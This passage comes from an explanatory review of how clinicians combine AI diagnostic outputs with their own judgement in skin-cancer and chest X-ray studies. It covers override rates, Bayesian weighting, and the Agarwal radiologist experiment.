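| Dermatologists | 81.8% | 86.5% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Residents and interns | 77.8% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 87.6% |
| Others, such as general practitioners, nurse practitioners and medical students | 66.3% | 79.3% | 70.1% | 80.9% |

Dermatologists gained the least sensitivity, though their specificity rose about as much as the residents'. The rows draw on different sets of studies, so some of the variation must come from differences in tasks and software. The pooled results also omit the AI's performance on its own, so they can't show how much of the available improvement each group missed.

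Specialists could gain less from AI simply because they make fewer mistakes for it to correct. Salinas, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, found that AI was only slightly more accurate than expert dermatologists, with a sensitivity of 86.3% against 84.2% and a specificity of 78.4% against 74.4%. Compared with generalists, the AI had a much higher sensitivity (92.5% against 64.6%) but a lower specificity.

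Specialists also change their diagnoses less often. In PanDerm's study of 128 conditions, readers with dermatology training changed 12.9% of their diagnoses after seeing the AI's suggestions, compared with 28.6% for generalists. This doesn't prove that specialists listen less, because more accurate readers disagree with a good AI less often. Their changes were at least as useful. Dividing each group's gain by the share of diagnoses it changed gives about 1.9 grades per change for the dermatology group and 1.6 for the generalists. The comparison is rough because the paper averages those gains over conditions, not readers.

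In Tschandl's experiment, experts whose diagnosis differed from the AI's top choice switched 29.8% of the time if they had been confident and 53.9% if they hadn't. The least experienced raters tended to accept the AI's answer even when they had been confident. So experts do follow the AI less, but in that experiment this did little harm because they were usually right when they were confident.

Overriding correct AI reads hurt the performance of Maron's dermatologists much more. They were all specialists, and the AI scored 17 points higher than they did, but they kept most of their wrong answers when it was right. Their knowledge can't explain why they gained so little from the AI.

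Inexperienced clinicians don't always follow the AI's answers either. Salinas and colleagues list a 2020 experiment by Lucius and colleagues in which general practitioners had 45 seconds to sort each image into one of seven diagnoses. Alone, they were right 17% of the time, barely better than guessing. With the AI they reached 42%, but the AI alone scored 77%, so they could have gained another 35 points by copying its answers.

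Another study in the same review, by Lee and colleagues, tested 60 physicians on melanomas of the palms and soles. The group was split equally among dermatologists, residents and general physicians. With some clinical information about each patient, they were right 79.0% of the time, and adding the AI raised this to 86.9%. The AI alone reached 94% on the images.

Specialists' knowledge is a good explanation for their smaller gains when the AI is only slightly better than they are. When the AI is much better, both specialists and generalists reject too many of its correct answers.

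Readers who are much less accurate than the AI may still add useful information to the AI's. Hekler and colleagues used a formula to combine the separate answers of 112 dermatologists and a neural network, without asking anyone to reconsider. The dermatologists were right 42.9% of the time, the network 81.6%, and the combination 83.0%. The combination was only 1.4 points better than the network alone, but most of the assisted clinicians in these studies didn't beat the AI at all.

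### With the patient in the room

A clinician who sees the patient can feel the lesion, ask how long it has been there and compare it with the patient's other moles. But only 4 of the 12 studies that Krakowski and colleagues reviewed took place in clinical practice. In one of them, Han and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 576 South Korean patients with suspected skin cancer to an examination with or without AI. The doctors were four dermatology residents and four trainees from other fields, and they weren't allowed to use a dermatoscope. The doctors did worse when the AI was wrong. Kim and colleagues (2022) used a similar design with 285 patients and 18 trainee doctors. Neither trial tested experienced dermatologists, who might have the strongest grounds for overruling the software.

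A Swiss study tested dermatologists, but its reference standard makes overrides hard to count. When nobody biopsied a lesion, the researchers accepted the diagnosis if the dermatologist and two AI tools agreed on it, so only a biopsy could show that a dermatologist was right to overrule the AI. Krakowski and colleagues kept only the biopsied lesions in their pooled analysis.

More recent work has done little to fill the gap. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, searched for studies up to July 2025 that had enrolled patients as they came to the clinic and used dermoscopy. They found 11, and only one reported sensitivity and specificity for dermatologists working with AI. That study was by Winkler, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Diagnostic Performance of Dermatologists Cooperating With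 a Convolutional Neural Network*. In it, 22 dermatologists assessed 228 lesions in 188 patients, with these results:

| Reader | Melanomas caught, of 38 | Other lesions cleared, of 190 | Correct in total, of 228 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist alone | 32 | 137 | 169 |
| AI alone | 31 | 169 | 200 |
| Dermatologist with AI | 38 | 159 | 197 |

The counts, which come from Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues' review, show that the assisted dermatologists caught every melanoma. The review's text mistakenly gives their sensitivity as 91.9%, which is the average of their sensitivity and specificity.

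The AI alone had slightly higher overall accuracy than the dermatologists who used it, but few patients would choose the AI alone. The assisted dermatologists caught the 7 melanomas that it missed, with 10 more false alarms. They also cleared 159 of the harmless lesions. If they had flagged every lesion that either an unaided dermatologist or the AI would flag, they would have cleared at most 137, the number dermatologists cleared alone. The AI evidently helped them withdraw false alarms, and they still overruled it when it missed a melanoma.

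This is the best clinical evidence that a dermatologist's overrides can be useful. But it comes from only 38 melanomas, and catching all 38 is consistent with a long-run miss rate of up to about 8%. HCPLive reports that the dermatologists with the least dermoscopy experience improved the most.

Overruling the AI was also often right in a 2023 clinical study by Menzies and colleagues, which Laiouar-Pedari's review includes. Expert dermatologists correctly diagnosed 34 of 55 melanomas and novices 23. One algorithm identified 28. A second identified only 9, so an expert who accepted all its negative results would have missed the other 46. Both algorithms were better than the experts at recognising lesions that weren't melanoma, with specificities of 94% and 98% compared with 85.5%.

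### Naming a lesion and deciding whether it is cancer

PanDerm did less well on harder cases. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot et al., 2026) compared it with 652 physicians on 1,117 cases that included rare and atypical lesions. The physicians chose between nine diagnostic categories and were right 65.9% of the time on average. Those with more than ten years' experience were right 74.2% of the time, compared with 72.2% for PanDerm and 56.7% for an older neural network. A version of PanDerm that also used ordinary photographs and patient details scored 66.3%, even though such details should help.

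No physician saw the AI's answers in this study, so it can't show how physicians would have used them. It does show that PanDerm's 81% in the earlier dermoscopy study depended on the cases and the number of categories. Experts who always deferred to PanDerm here would have scored two points lower on average.

PanDerm did better than the physicians at separating benign from malignant lesions. According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, the average of its sensitivity and specificity was 82% and its specificity was 94%, while the physicians scored 65% on both measures. The expert dermatologists still had the highest sensitivity. PanDerm's figures imply a sensitivity of about 70%, so it missed roughly three in ten malignant lesions at the cut-off used.

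Someone can be good at naming lesions and worse at telling whether they are cancerous, or the reverse. A dermatologist who names most lesions correctly but calls every doubtful one a melanoma will score well on diagnosis and raise many false alarms. A model that labels a squamous cell carcinoma as a basal cell carcinoma has the wrong diagnosis but has still correctly classified the lesion as malignant.

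*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference. The study followed the first 1,230 lesions that an NHS hospital department in north-west England assessed with DERM, a commercial system that sorts suspected skin cancers. DERM's diagnosis matched the laboratory result in 28.6% of the 318 lesions that dermatologists biopsied and that no one had checked remotely beforehand. The sensitivity and specificity below also include 35 biopsied lesions that a dermatologist had checked remotely.

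| What counts as correct | DERM | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| The exact diagnosis | 28.6% | 61.6% |
| The right type of lesion | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Calling a cancer a cancer (sensitivity) | 95.3% | 88.5% |
| Calling a harmless lesion harmless (specificity) | 21% | 61% |

DERM is designed to err on the side of caution. Earnshaw and colleagues give the example of a lesion that the software gives a 95% chance of being a harmless mole and a 5% chance of being a melanoma. The software may label it a melanoma so that a dermatologist sees the patient. That diagnosis will be wrong 19 times out of 20, but the label may still be good advice about whom to refer. A dermatologist who writes "mole" on the form and takes a biopsy to make sure has overridden the diagnosis while still following the advice.

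The dermatologists in this study could see DERM's label, so their results are for clinicians with AI assistance. Their right overrides on the exact diagnosis outnumbered their wrong ones by 33 per 100 lesions, but they seem to have done worse than DERM at identifying cancer. Judging from the percentages, DERM flagged 141 of about 148 cancers, while the dermatologists listed cancer as their first diagnosis for 131. But they had biopsied all 148, so no patient in this group missed a diagnosis because of an override.

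The biopsied lesions are also an unusual sample, because dermatologists had already discharged many patients whose lesions looked harmless. Without biopsies, no one knows how often DERM was right about those lesions. Its specificity of 21% applies to harmless lesions that looked worrying enough to biopsy, and would probably be higher across all referrals.

Dermatologists did correct some dangerous mistakes at an earlier stage. NHS policy now allows software to assess skin cancer referrals without a human check, but this hospital had a dermatologist review every case that DERM proposed to discharge. The dermatologists remotely reviewed 311 lesions that DERM had diagnosed and sent 80 for an appointment. Four of the 80 were cancers that DERM had classified as benign: three basal cell carcinomas and one squamous cell carcinoma. Whether finding four cancers justifies the extra appointments depends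 partly on cost, which the study didn't examine.

Tschandl's team had seen a similar split between diagnosis and detection on photographs that patients took themselves. Their software correctly diagnosed 53.9% of the images but flagged 95.2% of the patients with skin cancer, along with about four in ten of those without it. In another part of the study, 11 doctors reconsidered their own past cases with the AI's help. The share they diagnosed correctly rose from 55.6% to 75.0%, but they changed only 7 of 45 decisions on benign lesions from removal to monitoring.

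Counting overrides therefore requires choosing which decision to score. Suppose a patient has a melanoma, the AI calls it a basal cell carcinoma and the dermatologist calls it a mole. Both diagnoses are wrong, so the override doesn't change diagnostic accuracy. But if the question is whether the lesion is cancer, the AI was right and the dermatologist wrongly overrode it, which could be fatal.

Earnshaw and colleagues suggest that DERM should show dermatologists only whether a lesion is likely to be malignant, premalignant or benign. Dermatologists would still see the warning, but not a specific diagnosis that is usually wrong. These categories would suit a decision about whether to biopsy, though a probability of malignancy did not help Tschandl's raters when they had to name the lesion.

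## How a rational reader would combine an AI score with their own reading

The reader studies show that clinicians often fail to benefit from a correct AI read, but not how much the read should have changed their minds. A radiologist who thinks pneumonia is unlikely should consider it more likely after a positive AI read, and Bayes' rule gives the size of that change. We can use this as a benchmark to distinguish reasonable overrides from mistaken ones.

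### Odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. If a radiologist puts the probability of pneumonia at 0.20, the odds are 0.25 (0.20 ÷ 0.80). The strength of an AI score is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how often patients with the disease get that score divided by how often patients without it do. If 50% of patients with pneumonia get a certain score and 5% of other patients do, the likelihood ratio is 10. Multiplying the radiologist's odds by 10 gives 2.5, which is a probability of 0.71.

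Software that gives a number usually displays a probability or a score, not a likelihood ratio. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, the reader can find the likelihood ratio by dividing the odds they imply by the odds of the disease among all patients. If 10% of patients have the disease and the AI gives this patient a probability of 0.53, the odds have risen from about 0.11 to 1.11, so the likelihood ratio is 10. The radiologist's 0.20 and the AI's 0.53 therefore combine to 0.71, higher than either. Averaging them would give about 0.36, which is too low because both figures are well above 10%, so each is a separate reason to suspect disease.

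Two independent reads can be far more informative than one when a disease is rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 patient in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. If one of them flags a patient and the other's result isn't yet known, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If the reads are independent and both flag the patient, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if the AI flags exactly the same patients as the doctor, the chance stays at 6.5% when both flag.

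Even a rational reader will sometimes override a correct AI read. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 2% and then sees an AI read with a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the probability to 17%. A radiologist who acts only when disease is more likely than not should override the AI. About one in six such patients will have the disease, and in those cases the override will count as wrong. The number of wrong overrides alone therefore can't show that clinicians reason badly. A better test is whether their final probabilities match the evidence they had.

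### Giving the AI too little or too much weight

Agarwal and colleagues describe departures from Bayes' rule with an equation adapted from the economist David Grether, who used it to study errors in probability judgements:

**final log-odds = b × log of the AI's likelihood ratio + d × reader's own log-odds**

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so the AI read and the reader's own judgement can each have a weight, b and d respectively. When both weights equal 1, the reader follows Bayes' rule, as long as the likelihood ratio accounts for what the reader already knows.

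*Automation neglect* means that b is smaller than d. Suppose the radiologist who starts at a 0.20 probability of disease sees an AI read with a likelihood ratio of 10. With d = 1 and b = 0.26, the value Agarwal's team estimated for their radiologists, the AI read multiplies the odds by only 1.8 (10 to the power 0.26). The radiologist ends up at 0.31 instead of 0.71. If they treat only when disease is more likely than not, they will override a read they should have accepted.

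*Automation bias* means that b is larger than d. Suppose the same radiologist sees a weaker AI read, with a likelihood ratio of 3. The correct probability is 0.43, so they still shouldn't treat, but with b = 1.5 they reach 0.57 and treat. Overweighting a very strong AI read would do less harm, because the read would justify treatment even at its proper weight.

The two weights can also be equal but both too low. A reader with b = d = 0.5 favours neither source, but their estimate is too close to 50% whatever the evidence.

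Real AI software makes b hard to measure because nobody knows exactly how strong each read is. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, instead used a hypothetical AI tool whose accuracy they set. They asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to judge written cases of suspected urinary infection before and after seeing a test result. Some were told that the result came from an AI tool, and others that it came from a urine dipstick with the same stated accuracy. Physicians changed their probability estimates 41% less in response to the AI result than to the dipstick result.

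The physicians also gave positive AI results about the right weight but negative ones too little. By the figures Huang and colleagues cite for the dipstick's white-blood-cell test, a positive result roughly doubles the odds of infection, while a negative one cuts them by about two-thirds, so a negative result should change a physician's mind more. The physicians allowed for this with the dipstick but not with the AI, and they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

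This survey used no real patients or images and was published as a discussion paper before peer review. It still shows that a doctor can underweight a result just because it comes from AI, since the accuracy was the same in both groups.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A radiologist and an AI system may rely on the same feature of an X-ray. Suppose the radiologist sees a pale patch and puts the chance of pneumonia at 0.50. The AI gives a score with a likelihood ratio of 4, but only because it has detected the same patch. Among patients with that patch, the score is equally common whether or not they have pneumonia. Its likelihood ratio for this radiologist is therefore 1, and the probability should stay at 0.50. A radiologist who treats the score as independent evidence will multiply the odds by 4 and reach 0.80.

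Agarwal and colleagues call this error *signal dependence neglect*. In their equation it affects the likelihood ratio, not the weights, so a reader can have b = d = 1 and still get the wrong answer. The reader uses the AI read's strength among patients in general instead of its strength among patients who look the same to them as this one.

The error can even move a reader in the wrong direction. In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 10% have a disease. The AI gives 100 of the patients a probability of 0.3, and the radiologist, working alone, gives 50 of the patients 0.8. Both sets of probabilities are accurate on average.

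| Patients | With the disease | Without it | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| AI probability of 0.3 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Radiologist's probability of 0.8 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Both | 4 | 3 | 57% |

For patients whom the radiologist strongly suspects of having the disease, an AI probability of 0.3 is evidence against it, even though 0.3 is three times the base rate. Of 50 such patients, the AI gives a score this low to 4 of the 40 who have the disease and 3 of the 10 who don't. Perhaps the radiologist has seen a large opacity, and the AI usually scores such an opacity much higher when it really is disease. The radiologist should lower their probability of disease from 0.80 to 0.57, but one who ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own will raise it to 0.94.

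The same score can also be stronger evidence than it looks. Among the 950 patients whom the radiologist doesn't strongly suspect, 60 have the disease, or about 6%. Of those 950, 93 get an AI probability of 0.3, and 26 of the 93 have the disease, or 28%. A radiologist who ignored the overlap would raise their estimate from 6% to only 21%, so the AI would help, but less than it could.

Telling readers about the overlap may not be enough. In part of the Danish study, researchers told the physicians that the AI tool had already used the dipstick result in its prediction. When the physicians saw both results, they still changed their probabilities almost as much as when the two were independent. They were also more likely to prescribe antibiotics when they saw a positive AI result with the redundant positive dipstick than when they saw an equally informative AI result alone.

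### When seeing the AI read can do harm

A reader who follows Bayes' rule and knows how reliable the AI is can't expect to do worse by seeing its output, because they can always ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues prove two propositions about readers who make the errors described above.

If d = 1, a reader who underweights the AI but allows correctly for overlap can expect to do at least as well with the AI as without it, whatever the two reads are and whatever the relative harms of a missed disease and a false alarm. Suppose the reader wouldn't have treated the patient without the AI but decides to treat after seeing its read. The AI's evidence was strong enough to change the decision at reduced weight, so it would also have changed it at full weight. The same argument applies when the reader decides not to treat after seeing the AI read, so a Bayesian would have made every change this reader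 makes.

Some of those changes will still turn out badly, because even good evidence sometimes misleads. The reader can also do worse than the AI alone. In the underweighting example, the AI's probability was 0.53, enough to treat if the cut-off is 0.50. The radiologist moved only from 0.20 to 0.31 and didn't treat. Seeing the AI read did no harm, since they wouldn't have treated without it either, but accepting the AI's probability would have been better.

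The guarantee fails if the reader overweights the AI, as in the automation bias example, or if d isn't 1. Suppose missing the disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, so it's worth treating anyone whose probability of disease is above one in three. A reader who puts the probability at 0.32 shouldn't treat. But if d is 0.88, a completely uninformative AI read will move them to 0.34, because the lower weight on their own judgement pulls it towards 50%, and they will treat the patient. Agarwal's team estimated d at 0.88 for their radiologists, which is close to 1, but the guarantee still doesn't strictly apply.

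The other proposition is that a reader who ignores overlap can do worse with the AI than without it, for any positive values of b and d. In the pale patch example, if treatment is risky enough to require a probability of 0.70, the radiologist should not treat at 0.50. But counting the patch twice raises their estimate to 0.80, so they treat despite having no new evidence.

This result shows only that harmful cases are possible. A reader who ignores overlap may still gain from the AI overall if those cases are uncommon. Underweighting alone can't explain why assistance would reliably worsen decisions for some range of AI reads. Readers who show that pattern must also be making another error, such as double counting.

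Underweighting the AI also reduces the error from double counting. With b = 0.26 and d = 1, the radiologist who counts the pale patch twice reaches 0.59 instead of 0.80 and correctly leaves the patient untreated. In the 1,000-patient example, the radiologist rises to 0.85 instead of 0.94. Training radiologists to give the AI more weight without teaching them about overlap could therefore make some of their decisions worse.

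### How much overlap is too much

Amin and colleagues ask when a reader who ignores overlap gains from AI on average. They separate the effect of assistance into two parts:

**gain from assistance = value of the AI's new information − cost of using it badly**

The potential benefit of an AI score is how much it would improve an ideal reader's decisions beyond what they could achieve with what they already know. An actual reader's loss depends on how far their decisions are from the ideal reader's. If this loss is larger than the benefit, AI assistance does harm.

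A more accurate AI system may therefore be no more useful as an assistant. If it improves by finding more of what an expert already sees, it will score higher when tested alone but still add little to the expert's own reading. The same system could be very useful to a novice. Even an ideal reader gains less from a given AI system as their own expertise grows.

To calculate the two parts, Amin's team make strong simplifying assumptions. The reader estimates a quantity that follows a bell curve, such as the size of a tumour, and the penalty for an error is the square of its size. There are many equally informative clues, and the reader and the AI each see some of them and take the average. *Overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the reader already has. The reader knows how precise both averages are and weights them accordingly, but wrongly assumes that they share no clues, and so double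 counts without underweighting the AI.

The best arrangement then depends on the overlap and on the AI's precision, which is higher when its errors are smaller. The table uses the three overlaps that Amin and colleagues plot, and its cut-offs follow from their formulas. It assumes that the reader's precision is 1 and that what anyone knows before looking has the same precision.

| Overlap | Reader alone is best | Assisted reader is best | AI alone is best |
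|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | AI precision below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | AI precision below 0.68 | Between 0.68 and 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | AI precision below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

At 67% overlap, an AI system with half the reader's precision makes the reader slightly worse, raising the average squared error from 0.500 to 0.507. With an AI system that matches the reader's precision, an ideal reader would cut the error by 0.045. Double counting takes away 0.027 of that reduction, so the actual reader cuts the error by 0.018, about two-fifths as much as the ideal reader.

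In this model, assistance always beats the reader alone when overlap is below 50%, however weak the AI is. Above 50%, assistance from a weak AI does harm. With the values in the table, once overlap reaches 75%, assistance is not the best arrangement at any level of precision, and the more precise of the reader and the AI should decide alone. Agarwal and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their experiment, that most cases should go to a radiologist or to the AI and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's output.

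Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone will eventually do best if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. This follows only if AI can become precise enough to pass the cut-off. They assume that a better system draws more clues at random from the same pool, so overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves. But a system that reads only the image could use every clue in it while the radiologist still has useful information from the patient's history. With a fully rational reader, AI alone would never be more accurate than the two together.

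Nobody knows the overlap for mammograms, chest X-rays or skin lesions, and Amin's team leave measuring it to future work. Software and clinicians can use different clues from the same image. The skin software, for example, relied on sun damage around a lesion, which was plainly visible but which many clinicians had overlooked.

### What the models leave out

The Grether equation measures how far readers depart from Bayes' rule, but not why. A radiologist with a low b may combine probabilities badly, or may combine them well but believe the AI is less accurate than it is. Agarwal and colleagues take no position on which explanation is right. Accurate information about the software could correct a mistaken belief, but it might do little for a radiologist who combines probabilities badly.

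A single value of b can also hide large differences between people. About a third of the Danish physicians largely ignored the AI tool. If a third had ignored it completely and the rest had treated it exactly like a dipstick, the average response would have been 33% lower, which is most of the 41% that Huang and colleagues found. A campaign to make every physician trust AI somewhat more would be poorly targeted for such a group. The physicians also treated positive and negative results differently, which a model with one weight for both cannot capture.

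Bayes' rule also does not correct errors in the reader's own probability. If disease is present in 40% of the cases that a radiologist rates at 0.20, updating correctly from 0.20 will still give the wrong probability. The framework from Amin and colleagues leaves out this kind of overconfidence, along with distrust of algorithms and anything readers learn from using the same system repeatedly.

Clinics rarely provide the numbers that the calculation needs. To work out a likelihood ratio from a flag or a mark, a radiologist needs to know how often the software marks diseased and healthy patients at that hospital. The right ratio also depends on what the radiologist has already noticed, so the manufacturer can't supply it in advance. For a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses, the clinician would have to weigh the evidence for each against the others.

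Both models assume that the clinician has finished their own reading before seeing the AI's. In practice, an AI mark may lead a radiologist to check a part of the image they had skipped and find a tumour there themselves. The mark is then evidence in itself and has also led to new evidence. If the AI leaves an image unmarked, the radiologist may search it less carefully, and even a perfect calculation would then be based on a worse reading.

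## The randomised experiment with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays

Agarwal and colleagues designed their experiment to measure how far radiologists depart from Bayes' rule. This requires knowing what each radiologist thought before and after seeing an AI read, and how much the read should have changed their mind. The paper has been revised more than once. The June 2023 version covered 180 radiologists and reported that the AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of them. The version of August 12, 2026 covered 227 radiologists and reported that the AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

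### What the radiologists saw and reported

The cases were 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system, all adults with no earlier X-ray on file. The experiment had four conditions: radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's output, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's note, which could be a detailed list of suspected problems or just the word "Trauma".

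The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that researchers at Stanford had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. None of the images in the experiment came from its training set. CheXpert gave probabilities but did not mark the images.

The radiologists used a slider to report how likely each condition was. Unless they had ruled a condition out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad conditions, airspace opacity (pale areas in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (a problem with the heart or the central part of the chest). The five experts who set the reference standard worked at Mount Sinai and saw the clinical history as well as the X-ray.

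Before starting, the radiologists read about how CheXpert worked and how it had performed against other radiologists. They looked at 50 example X-rays with its output, apparently without the correct answers, and had to pass a short test. One question checked that they knew the AI didn't use the clinical history. Few expressed open distrust in a survey afterwards, with 16% calling the AI inaccurate and 13% thinking it unlikely to help in practice.

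### Three designs

Radiologists' time is expensive, so the team had each participant read X-rays under all four conditions instead of hiring a separate group for each. It used three designs to do this.

| Design | Radiologists | Patients per radiologist | Reads per radiologist | Same patient with and without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | 60 | No |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | 240 | Yes, at least two weeks apart |
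| 3 | 35 | 50 | 100 | Yes, always without AI first |

In design 1, each radiologist read 15 patients in each condition, in random order, and never saw a patient twice. This cleanly tests whether AI helps on average, but it can't show how a radiologist's opinion of a particular patient changes.

In Design 2, staff radiologists at VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients' X-rays in all four conditions over four sessions. The gap between sessions, or *washout*, seems to have been long enough for them to forget the AI's probabilities. Their own estimates moved towards the AI's probability when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

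In Design 3, which doesn't depend on forgetting, radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it. As in any sequential study, the second look could also have changed their answers. The average results were similar in all three designs.

### The AI changed opinions but not average accuracy

The AI had an AUC of 0.85 for the two main conditions. Agarwal's team used a simple formula to combine each radiologist's unassisted probability with the AI's. The combination had a higher AUC than 86% of the radiologists. Its AUC of 0.88 was also higher than the AI's, so the radiologists had information that could improve the AI's predictions.

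To measure accuracy, the team compared each reported probability with the experts' verdict, counted as 1 if the condition was present and 0 if it wasn't. A radiologist who reports 0.30 for a condition that the experts consider present has an error of 0.70. When radiologists saw only the X-ray, their average error was 0.226.

Showing radiologists the AI's output brought their probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's, so they weren't ignoring it. But their average error was 0.229, slightly higher than without the AI's output. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the confidence interval rules out an average improvement of more than about 2%. The AI also slowed the radiologists down by about 4%.

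Clinical history, which included notes and laboratory results, reduced the average error by 4.0%, to 0.217. Having both the history and the AI produced no measurable extra benefit. The AI helped radiologists less than the history did, even though it outperforms most radiologists at reading X-rays.

The team also recorded treatment and follow-up decisions, which matched the experts' verdict 73.2% of the time. Never recommending follow-up would have matched it about 85% of the time, because the experts found each condition in only about one patient in seven. But the radiologists were not trying to maximise agreement. Their choices imply that the median radiologist considered a missed condition about twice as bad as a false alarm, and so would recommend follow-up once the probability of a condition reached about one in three.

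### Gains on low scores and losses on middling ones

The average combines two opposite effects. Radiologists became more accurate when they saw that the AI gave a condition a probability below 0.2, but less accurate when they saw a middling probability, such as 0.4. Treatment and follow-up decisions showed the same pattern.

The 2023 version reported gains when the AI's probability was close to 0 or 1. In the 2026 version, the evidence is clear only for probabilities near 0. Radiologists also seemed to improve at probabilities between 0.6 and 0.8, but this could be chance, and too few cases scored above 0.8 to say much about them.

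The effect also depended on what radiologists thought without the AI. Radiologists who had been unsure became more accurate with it, and those who had been confident that a condition was absent became less accurate.

Inconsistency between readings probably exaggerates this second pattern. A radiologist who reports 0.05 on one reading will tend to report a higher number on another, even without AI, because 0.05 is near the bottom of the scale. Most such patients don't have the condition, so the higher number counts as a larger error. Sorting cases by the AI's score avoids this problem because the score for an image never changes. The losses on cases with middling AI scores are therefore the stronger evidence of harm.

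Underweighting alone can't explain those losses, as the previous section showed, so something else must have gone wrong.

### Estimating the weights

The estimates of b (the weight on the AI read) and d (the weight on the radiologist's own judgement) come from the 68 radiologists in designs 2 and 3, not from all 227. Two of the numbers in the equation come from the radiologists' probabilities with and without the AI. The third, the strength of the AI read, is harder to obtain because it depends on what the radiologist had already noticed in the image, which nobody can observe.

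Agarwal's team used the radiologist's unassisted probabilities as a substitute for the radiologist's full reading of the X-ray. They trained a statistical model to predict the experts' verdict from these probabilities and the AI's. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of airspace opacity at 0.20, and the model predicts 0.50 when the AI's output is added. The odds have risen from 0.25 to 1, so the AI read has a likelihood ratio of 4 for this radiologist. This method works only if the reported probabilities capture everything in the radiologist's reading that overlaps with the AI's evidence.

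The calculation is simpler for a radiologist who ignores overlap. It leaves out what the radiologist saw and compares how often the experts found the condition among patients with that AI score to how often they found it among all patients.

Random variation in the radiologists' answers could also distort the weights. To reduce this problem, the team used the part of each radiologist's unassisted answer that could be predicted from other radiologists' answers to the same case. They then fitted three versions of the equation. The *J-statistic* in the table measures how badly each version fits, so lower is better.

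| What the radiologist is assumed to do | b | d | J-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the overlap | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Allow for overlap on the condition in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Allow for overlap across all conditions | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The version that ignores overlap fits far better than the other two, and a formal test rejects both in its favour (p < 0.001). It also fits best when the team analyses every condition the AI covered. In all three versions b is well below d, so the finding that radiologists underweight the AI doesn't depend on which version is right.

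Radiologists' responses to middling scores help explain the result. When the AI gave a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, radiologists who saw it raised their own probability on average, although a reader following Bayes' rule would have lowered it. Ignoring overlap leads to this mistake, as in the 1,000-patient example.

To test this more directly, Agarwal's team sorted cases by what should happen to a reader who ignores overlap. In some cases, that reader would move in the right direction without overshooting. In others, the reader might overshoot or would move in the wrong direction. Negative numbers in the table mean seeing the AI read reduced the error.

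| Expected response when ignoring overlap | Share of cases | Observed change in error | Predicted if radiologists ignore overlap | Predicted if they allow for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.018 | −0.143 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | +0.001 | −0.008 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | +0.023 | −0.060 |

Weighting the observed changes by their share of cases gives +0.002, almost the same as the average effect in the whole experiment. The AI helped a lot in a quarter of cases, and smaller losses in the rest cancelled out the gain.

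The model in which radiologists ignore overlap predicts the right sign in every row, while the alternative predicts an improvement in all three. Double counting therefore explains the results better than underweighting alone, but not completely. The double-counting model gets the sizes badly wrong, especially in the first row, where it predicts less than a fifth of the gain. The sorting also relies on unassisted answers, so inconsistency between readings may have inflated some of the observed changes.

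### Underweighting without an override

A radiologist can underweight an AI read without overriding it. Suppose they start at a probability of 0.05 and see an AI read that should raise it to 0.30. With b = 0.26 and d = 1, they reach only 0.08. If they recommend follow-up only above a probability of 1/3, they would not recommend it at either 0.08 or 0.30, so underweighting the AI read does not change their decision.

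Agarwal's team measured this loss of influence, not the number of wrong overrides. CheXpert gave the radiologists probabilities rather than recommendations, so counting overrides would require choosing a cut-off at which each probability becomes a recommendation. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than Maron's skin lesion study that clinicians reject correct AI answers outright, but better evidence that they underuse the AI even when they partly agree with it.

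A check in the appendix makes the size of the underweighting less certain. Radiologists' probabilities don't always match how often the experts find disease, so the team corrected the unassisted probabilities for this and recalculated the weights. In the best-fitting version, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64. Both weights are still below 1 but are now nearly equal, so radiologists gave too little weight to both the AI and their own reading.

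The paper calls its results robust to this correction. The choice of model is robust, since the version that ignores overlap still fits best, but the large gap between b and d, which the paper calls automation neglect, hardly is. All three versions also fit much worse after the correction, so the new weights may be no more reliable than the old ones. The safest conclusion is that radiologists responded too little to the AI, and that how much they favoured their own judgement depends on how one interprets their probabilities.

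The weights also varied between radiologists. About 48% became more accurate with the AI, and re-analyses by Yu's team and by Martin have tried to predict which ones.

### Do radiologists only revise upwards?

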